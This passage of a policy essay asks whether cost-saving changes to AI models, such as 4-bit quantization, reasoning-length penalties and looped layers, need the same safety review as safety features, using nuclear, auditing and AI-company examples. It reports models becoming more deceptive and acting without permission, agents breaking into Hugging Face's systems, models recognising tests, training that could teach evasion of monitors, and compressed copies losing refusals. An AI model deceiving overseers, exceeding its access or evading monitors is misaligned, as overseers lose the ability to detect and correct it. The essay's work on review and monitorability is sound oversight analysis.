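which is above California's threshold. If a better design reached the same ability with half the computing, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵. The model would be just as dangerous as before, but California would no longer count it as a frontier model. The EU still would. Company frameworks avoid this problem where they measure capability directly, and OpenAI points out that its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds.

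Quantizing a finished model doesn't bring it below either threshold, because the computing used in the original training still counts. A distilled model might fall below both. A student model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, far below either threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but that would rarely bring the total up to a threshold.

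Under the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Quantization uses a tiny fraction of that amount, so the volunteers and small firms who make many of the 4-bit copies in circulation have no duty under these rules to check whether the copies still refuse harmful requests.

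### The missing system card for GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, with two smaller, cheaper versions. It advertised the main model as 26 percent cheaper than GPT-4o for a typical query. It published no system card, the document in which it normally reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card.

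The explanation is consistent with the *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version appeared the next day. A model that is less capable than others already on sale is unlikely to cross a new capability threshold. But safety can get worse without any gain in capability, and within ten days outside researchers had reported possible examples. Owain Evans found that GPT-4.1 gave malicious or deceptive answers more often than GPT-4o when both were fine-tuned on insecure code. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and permitted deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. A system card might not have revealed these problems, since OpenAI might not have run the same tests.

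In May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some of its safety results on a new evaluations web page. Smaller models have been better documented since then. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, also covered the mini and nano versions, and Anthropic published a full system card for its small Claude Haiku 4.5 that October. The companies published these cards largely by choice. Outsiders still can't tell whether California's law would require a report for a model like GPT-4.1, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computing went into training it.

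### What OpenAI added in 2026

Evidence about a model's capabilities can lead a developer to take expensive precautions. OpenAI tightened its internal rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

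OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference compute it covers, which makes the monitor an obvious place to look for savings. Switching to a cheaper monitor would be a cost-driven change to a safety feature, and a reviewer would need to know how much misconduct the cheaper one misses.

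By November, OpenAI had made monitorability part of its release process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Since internal use counts as deployment, the pre-deployment evaluation should happen before employees start using a model for practical work.

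This process would probably catch the hypothetical change if the developer made it before release, because reviewers would see a score of 0.70 instead of the 0.85 they expected. A change to a model already on sale is harder to catch, because the model has no further stage to enter. Many savings come after release, when engineers can see what a popular model costs to serve.

The reviewers would also need to know how low a score is too low. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The essay doesn't define "as needed" or give a minimum score. His earlier comparison with GPT-4's depth includes a number, but it describes existing models and isn't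 a promise about later ones. These statements are therefore weak limits on lost monitorability, since OpenAI could respect them and still release the model in the invented case.

A company can still stop a release when it has set no numerical limit. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. Testers could see these faults. A loss of monitorability is harder to act on because it makes such faults harder to find but is not evidence that any exist.

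On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines. Developers should

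- hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitors
- track whether the model recognises tests, and set levels at which that blocks further training
- keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter
- run live monitoring that can automatically pause a training run.

The first guideline protects monitorability directly. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A safety case limited to reinforcement learning would come too late to influence the choice of architecture, and possibly too early to cover decisions about how to compress or serve the finished model. OpenAI was still turning the guidelines into a formal framework in September, though by November it counted safety cases among its new processes.

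### Proposals that start from the design

Three proposals would make architecture itself a reason for review. In the mildest, from July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and limitations in system cards, and use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company that adopts a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might record that decision in the system card. If monitorability falls during training, the company might go back to an earlier version of the model.

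OpenAI has done much of this by publishing its tests and Astra's lower scores. It could argue that the suggestion about new architectures doesn't apply to Astra, because Astra still writes a chain of thought that monitors can partly rely on. Korbak and colleagues don't define how monitorable a chain of thought has to be, and they list this as a question for further research.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. This preference would last until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal numbers. The forum also wants companies to treat monitorability as "a key safety feature", for example by turning down a change that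 would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much harder to read.

The condition "all else equal" gives little protection against cost-driven choices, because all else is not equal when one design is cheaper. The forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. It is unclear whether a looped model would violate the norm, since it still needs a chain of thought when its reasoning is long enough.

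Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, is more precise. It asks companies to do three things:

1. Regularly report how much reasoning their architectures allow without readable text, and have outsiders verify the figures. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the measure.
2. Share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments.
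3. Publish a policy that explains which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how they would trade performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes partly because abandoning a design is cheaper before a company has built products on it. The outsiders wouldn't have to see the architecture, but they could interview employees, who would have a way to report false figures to them. To reveal less about its design, a company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's.

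Redwood also suggests that companies might share new evidence for an extra review whenever a new architecture or training method significantly increases the opaque serial depth of a near-frontier model, but it doesn't define "significantly". Unlike the company frameworks, this trigger would require a developer to report the increase even if the model's ability scores stayed the same. It would not cover the effect of a length penalty, though the regular monitorability tests might detect that up to six months later.

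Redwood accepts that companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, but argues that the public interest justifies it. A company might reasonably fear that competitors could learn something about its methods from even an approximate depth.

All three proposals are voluntary. A shared standard may come from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. California's existing law could also give a proposal like Redwood's some force. If a large developer wrote a depth limit or a minimum monitorability score into its official framework and then violated it, the attorney general could seek penalties.

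## Should cost-driven choices get the same scrutiny as safety features?

The best-supported rule is that the depth of a review should depend on how much harm a change could do if it went wrong, whether it is meant to save money or improve safety. Motive still matters, because people who gain from a decision tend to judge it too favourably, even when they are paid to be accurate. This bias is a good reason to have someone else review the change, but a weaker reason to spend longer reviewing every cost-saving change. In AI, these reviews have to be finished within days, because developers change their models far more often than utilities change reactors.

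### Equal scrutiny for every change

The argument for treating all changes alike has three premises:

- A saving can disable a safety function as completely as removing a safety feature can.
- Nobody can reliably tell in advance which savings will do so.
- Missing a dangerous change costs far more than reviewing a harmless one.

The fuel economy at Chernobyl supports the first premise, and the screening of San Onofre's new steam generators supports the second.

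The third premise doesn't account for reviewers' limited time. US nuclear utilities fully evaluate only about one in 100 of the changes they screen. If they evaluated all of them, the same staff could spend only about a hundredth as much time on each, so the few dangerous changes would get a worse review than they do now.

A defender of equal scrutiny can reply that "the same scrutiny" means the same first questions and standard of proof, even if the hours of review differ. But if reviewers set the hours according to the possible harm, this position is the same as the effect-based one.

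### Scrutiny by possible effect

This position holds that reviewers should spend most of their time on the changes with the worst possible failures, because the harm to people depends on what a change does, not why it was made. It assumes that a reviewer can estimate how bad a failure would be before doing a full review.

The assumption about estimating is the doubtful part, because whoever makes the estimate may lack imagination or may want the change to go ahead, as Boeing's staff did when they played down MCAS.

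The British nuclear practice of asking what could happen if the engineers were wrong deals with part of this problem, because reviewers don't have to foresee how a part will fail. An independent screener would remove some of the remaining bias, but neither precaution helps with a type of harm nobody has thought of.

### Extra scrutiny for savings

The case for reviewing cost-saving changes more strictly than safety features is that people who gain from a change underestimate its risks, and somebody in the company nearly always gains from a saving. Reviewers should therefore trust the proposer less and examine the change more closely.

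There is good evidence that interests distort judgment. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear right answer. They told half the auditors that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. This was a weak test, since the auditors knew the cases were hypothetical and the consent form mentioned bias.

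In two further experiments, members of the public advised the buyer or the seller of a company. Their valuations favoured the side they advised, even in private reports where they earned a bonus for matching a neutral panel's estimate. Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own biased figures. If so, even honest advisers can give biased valuations.

A larger experiment tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution as within the limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked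 a sample of their readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

These changes cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better people doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most. Some of the false reporting was probably deliberate, because many plants paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings.

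Pressure to meet financial targets may also affect safety. The business professors Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that injury rates were about 12 percent higher at US firms that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. The link was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. Something else about these firms could explain the correlation. Analysts may also improve safety as outside observers, since *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts.

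The main evidence against a general suspicion of the profit motive comes from nuclear power. From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups and found that safety had improved at the transferred reactors. Her measures included unplanned power changes, fires and workers' radiation doses. She suggests that owners became more careful because every shutdown cost them a lot of revenue.

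Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in this kind of research and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns, which were no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest reading is that the profit motive did no measurable harm, but neither study could measure the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman warns that owners have too little reason to prevent one because the law limits their liability. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and the result might not hold for a plant about to close.

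All these findings make sense if companies guard more carefully against failures that would cost them money than against failures that would mostly hurt others. A utility has a financial reason to worry about a cheap pump that might stop the reactor. An AI company may lose nothing when a shorter chain of thought hides a model's misbehaviour, at least until the misbehaviour causes visible damage. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking who would bear the losses from a failure than by asking whether the change saves money.

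Extra scrutiny for savings is also easy to avoid, because staff can describe a saving as something else, as BP employees could have done at the Macondo well. People can have a stake in safety proposals too, since suppliers profit from selling safety equipment and engineers get attached to their own ideas. Supporters of extra scrutiny can meet both objections by basing the rule on the reviewer's interests instead of how the change is labeled. Nobody who gains from a change would then classify or approve it. The Gujarat experiment supports this version of the rule, although it also included rechecks.

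### Lighter scrutiny for most savings

Most cost-saving choices are harmless, reviewing them takes time and money, and delay keeps older and possibly worse technology in use. On this view, a company should be free to make one unless someone has a specific reason to think it dangerous.

People often cite the cost of nuclear construction as evidence that heavy review raises costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the containment building, whose cost in the United States more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The study attributes about 30 percent of the increase directly to complying with safety rules, for example when inspections and quality checks slowed the work, and most of the rest to design changes and falling productivity. In an earlier survey, building workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent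 of scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and problems such as missing tools and materials.

The share due to safety could be higher than 30 percent, because Eash-Gates and colleagues count design changes separately even where safety was one of the aims, and they acknowledge that rules may have reduced productivity indirectly. Their detailed analysis also covers only the direct costs of one building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987.

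More importantly, the study measures the cost of building under safety rules, not the cost of reviewing a proposed saving, and it doesn't estimate how many accidents the rules prevented. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, writes that nobody knows whether the added rules were worth their cost. It finds that delays were worst where changing rules forced builders to redo work halfway through. That finding supports reviewing designs early and keeping the requirements stable more than it supports lighter review.

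Even if most cost-saving changes are harmless, one accident can cost more than all of them save. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes that save £100,000 each, and one of them causes a £1 billion accident. The changes save £100 million in total, a tenth of what the accident costs.

Supporters can reply that this leaves out the harm done by delay. A simple inequality includes both. A review that holds up a change for T years is worth doing if

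q × h × L > g × T

where q is the chance that the review finds and corrects a serious flaw, h is the harm the flaw would do each year, L is the number of years the change would stay in use, and g is the yearly benefit that people lose while they wait. Lighter review makes sense when h is small or g is large. A new casing colour would qualify, but a change to emergency cooling would usually not.

AI companies also argue against delay on the grounds that a careful company may lose its lead to a careless one. According to a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, Anthropic said in June that it couldn't simply pause its work on self-improving AI because the "least cautious actors" would catch up. The columnist replies that every company can reason this way, which makes the race more dangerous for everyone. The argument is also weak against a short review, because a day spent testing a cheaper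 version of a model is unlikely to decide who leads the industry.

### The safety plates at Fermi 1

In 1966, a part that engineers had added for safety caused a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the fuel. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), someone realised late in the design that molten fuel might collect at the bottom in an accident and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a cone-shaped guide to spread the fuel out and covered it with zirconium plates, which could withstand more heat than the steel underneath.

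Lochbaum's earlier article, *Meltdown Proof* (2013), explains that the plates were held in place by screws, and that investigators later thought the pressure of the flowing sodium had broken two of the plates loose. In June 1966, sensors showed temperatures 20 to 25 percent too high where sodium left some of the fuel assemblies. By August the readings were 40 to 47 percent higher than elsewhere. Workers suspected that the sensors might be faulty and moved four assemblies to find out.

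The operators restarted the reactor in October. On the 5th, radiation alarms sounded and they shut it down. A loose plate had blocked about 97 percent of the coolant flow to two assemblies, and both had partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports no abnormal release of radiation, but the reactor stayed shut for three years and nine months. The plant's staff removed the other plates because further analysis had found that the accident the plates were meant for was impossible.

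A rule that gave extra scrutiny only to cost-saving choices would not have applied to these plates. Equal scrutiny or an effect-based rule would have, because a loose object below the fuel can block its coolant whatever its purpose. Lochbaum believes reviewers could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. The importance of that question is easier to see afterwards, since reviewers could have asked it about every bolt in the vessel.

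Later designers found a solution that doesn't depend on predicting which part will break. Most later reactors of this type have had coolant inlets with holes in the sides, which a loose part can't easily cover (Touran, 2022).

### A cheaper design that is also safer

Some designs save money and reduce risk at the same time. A chemical plant that keeps a smaller stock of flammable liquid on site needs smaller tanks and has less to burn. Reviewers who gave cost-saving choices extra scrutiny would put such a design at a disadvantage because it is cheap, while reviewers who gave them less scrutiny would approve it without checking that it is safer.

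Claims that a design will be both safer and cheaper need checking. Westinghouse wanted its AP1000 reactor to be simpler, easier to build and safer. It relies on natural air flow to help cool the containment in an emergency, so it depends less on quick action by operators. But the air needs a gap between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so each layer has to stand without the other's support. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the steel had to be five times as thick as in the older design. The new design allowed cheaper steel and faster installation, but the extra thickness added more to the cost of the containment than those changes saved.

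The inequality gives an idea of how long a review of a safer design should take. Suppose a new plant would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. (These numbers are invented.) Waiting a year for a review costs

0.0001 − 0.00002 = 0.00008 expected accidents

Now suppose a hidden flaw would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000 a year for the plant's 30-year life. Finding and fixing it would prevent

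(0.001 − 0.00002) × 30 ≈ 0.029 expected accidents

Counting only accidents, the year's review is then worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 370 chance of finding such a flaw. The answer changes when the existing hazard is severe, so reviewers should review repairs such as replacing dangerous cladding first.

### A saving whose effect nobody can measure yet

Until recently, a developer that shortened a model's reasoning had no widely used test to show how much this weakened oversight. Under lighter scrutiny, the developer could go ahead because there was no evidence of harm. A full review wouldn't have helped much, because the reviewers couldn't have measured the loss either.

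Reviewers reward developers for not studying an unknown effect if they treat it as harmless, but they may block useful changes indefinitely if they treat it as unacceptable. A reasonable compromise is to make the company that wants the saving pay for the missing research. Until that research is done, the company could use the cheaper system only where it can quickly undo mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to prefer designs that need written reasoning is similar, because it applies only until researchers have an equally good way to monitor models. But it doesn't require anyone to do the research that would end the restriction.

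### How far do the engineering cases apply to AI?

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from known physics. By 1980, six years before the Chernobyl accident, Soviet analysts had worked out that an RBMK reactor's power could surge out of control if it lost its cooling water. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict when a model will refuse a request. Kaya compressed Qwen2.5-3B in four 4-bit formats and tested whether it would continue a harmful reply that had already begun. The format that most damaged the model's text prediction had no significant effect on this behaviour, while the other three all made the model more likely to continue. Expert review of plans alone is therefore less useful for an AI change than for a pump, and testing matters more.

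Nuclear reviewers also have agreed limits to compare a result with, such as a maximum radiation dose. No such limit exists for lost refusals or monitorability, which makes a review of an AI change less conclusive. Reviewers can compare a model with its previous version, but a series of small losses could then get through. If monitorability starts at 0.85 and falls by 1 percent a week, after a year it will be

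0.85 × 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.50

Comparing each version with the same fixed reference would reveal the decline.

In the inequality, the acceptable delay for review is proportional to how long a change stays in use, so faster-changing technologies allow less time for review. If a one-year review is reasonable for a plant that runs for 30 years, the equivalent for an AI model replaced after six months is about six days. An architecture may last for several generations of models, so its review can reasonably take longer.

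AI is much easier to test than a nuclear reactor. A developer can run thousands of harmful requests through an exact copy of a model overnight, but nobody can melt down a reactor as a test. A company can also withdraw a faulty update from its own servers within hours. It can't recall a model's weights once anyone can download them, so open models need more review before release.

An AI update can reach every customer at once, while a bad pump usually affects one plant. This favours more review for AI. AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so tests before release are less reliable for AI than for equipment such as steam generators. A change that makes a model harder to monitor also makes it harder to find out what those tests missed.

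### An illustrative screen for AI changes

The following screen is an illustration of how an effect-based review could work, not an existing standard. Before a change goes live, someone who doesn't gain from it answers three questions, on the assumption that the change might go wrong:

1. Could it alter which harmful requests the model refuses?
2. Could it make something dangerous possible that was out of reach before?
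3. Could it reduce what overseers can see?

If the answer to all three questions is clearly no, the developer records the reasons and goes ahead. If any answer is "yes" or "don't know", the developer tests the exact version customers will use against a fixed reference version. If the tests find a loss, or if no suitable test exists, the decision goes to reviewers who can stop the change.

The second question has to cover price as well as ability. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a difficult cyberattack in 10 percent of attempts, and an attacker can afford ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the model becomes 30 percent cheaper to run, the attacker can afford 14 attempts and the chance rises to 77 percent, although the model is no more capable.

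| | 4-bit quantization | Reasoning-length penalty | Looped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes, in either direction | Possibly | Possibly |
| Dangerous abilities | Mainly through lower cost | Mainly through lower cost | Yes |
| What overseers can see | Don't know | Yes | Yes |
| Next step | Test every compressed copy | Test monitorability before and after | Full review before training |

A developer that uses 4-bit quantization has to test each compressed copy, because results from other models or formats are a poor guide. Kadadekar found a possible way to decide which copies need the most attention. Copies that had lost refusals also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. Using a score based on four features of the wording, Kadadekar flagged all ten of the most worrying copies for full safety tests and put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar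 designed the score using the same 45 copies, so it may work less well on others. Copies made with AWQ or GPTQ should go straight to full tests, since so many of them lost refusals.

The tests also have to be large enough to detect small losses. In Kaya's jailbreak test, even with 400 prompts, the estimated change for Llama had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so a test of that size could easily miss a loss of 2 points. People should also check some of the results. In the other test, an AI judge found harmful content in 21 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, but Kaya's own labels implied 38 percent. Much of the gap involved replies that hit the length limit soon after they began to comply.

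A model trained with a penalty on reasoning length might still pass tests of refusals and ability, so the third question matters most. How much the lost reasoning matters depends on the model's job. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and fails against harms that don't. A penalty is therefore less worrying for a model that drafts short emails than for an agent that works on a company's software for hours.

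Looping a model's layers can increase how much it works out without writing anything down, so both the second and third questions lead to a review, which should happen before training. The column in Mint presents the reported looping in GPT-6 Astra as a commercial choice that trades visibility for efficiency. OpenAI's motive is open to dispute, but the screen would give the same result if the company had added the loops for safety.

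Better text prediction can also reduce what overseers see, so the third question would apply to most new frontier models without loops too, and reviewers would have to check monitorability for nearly every major model.
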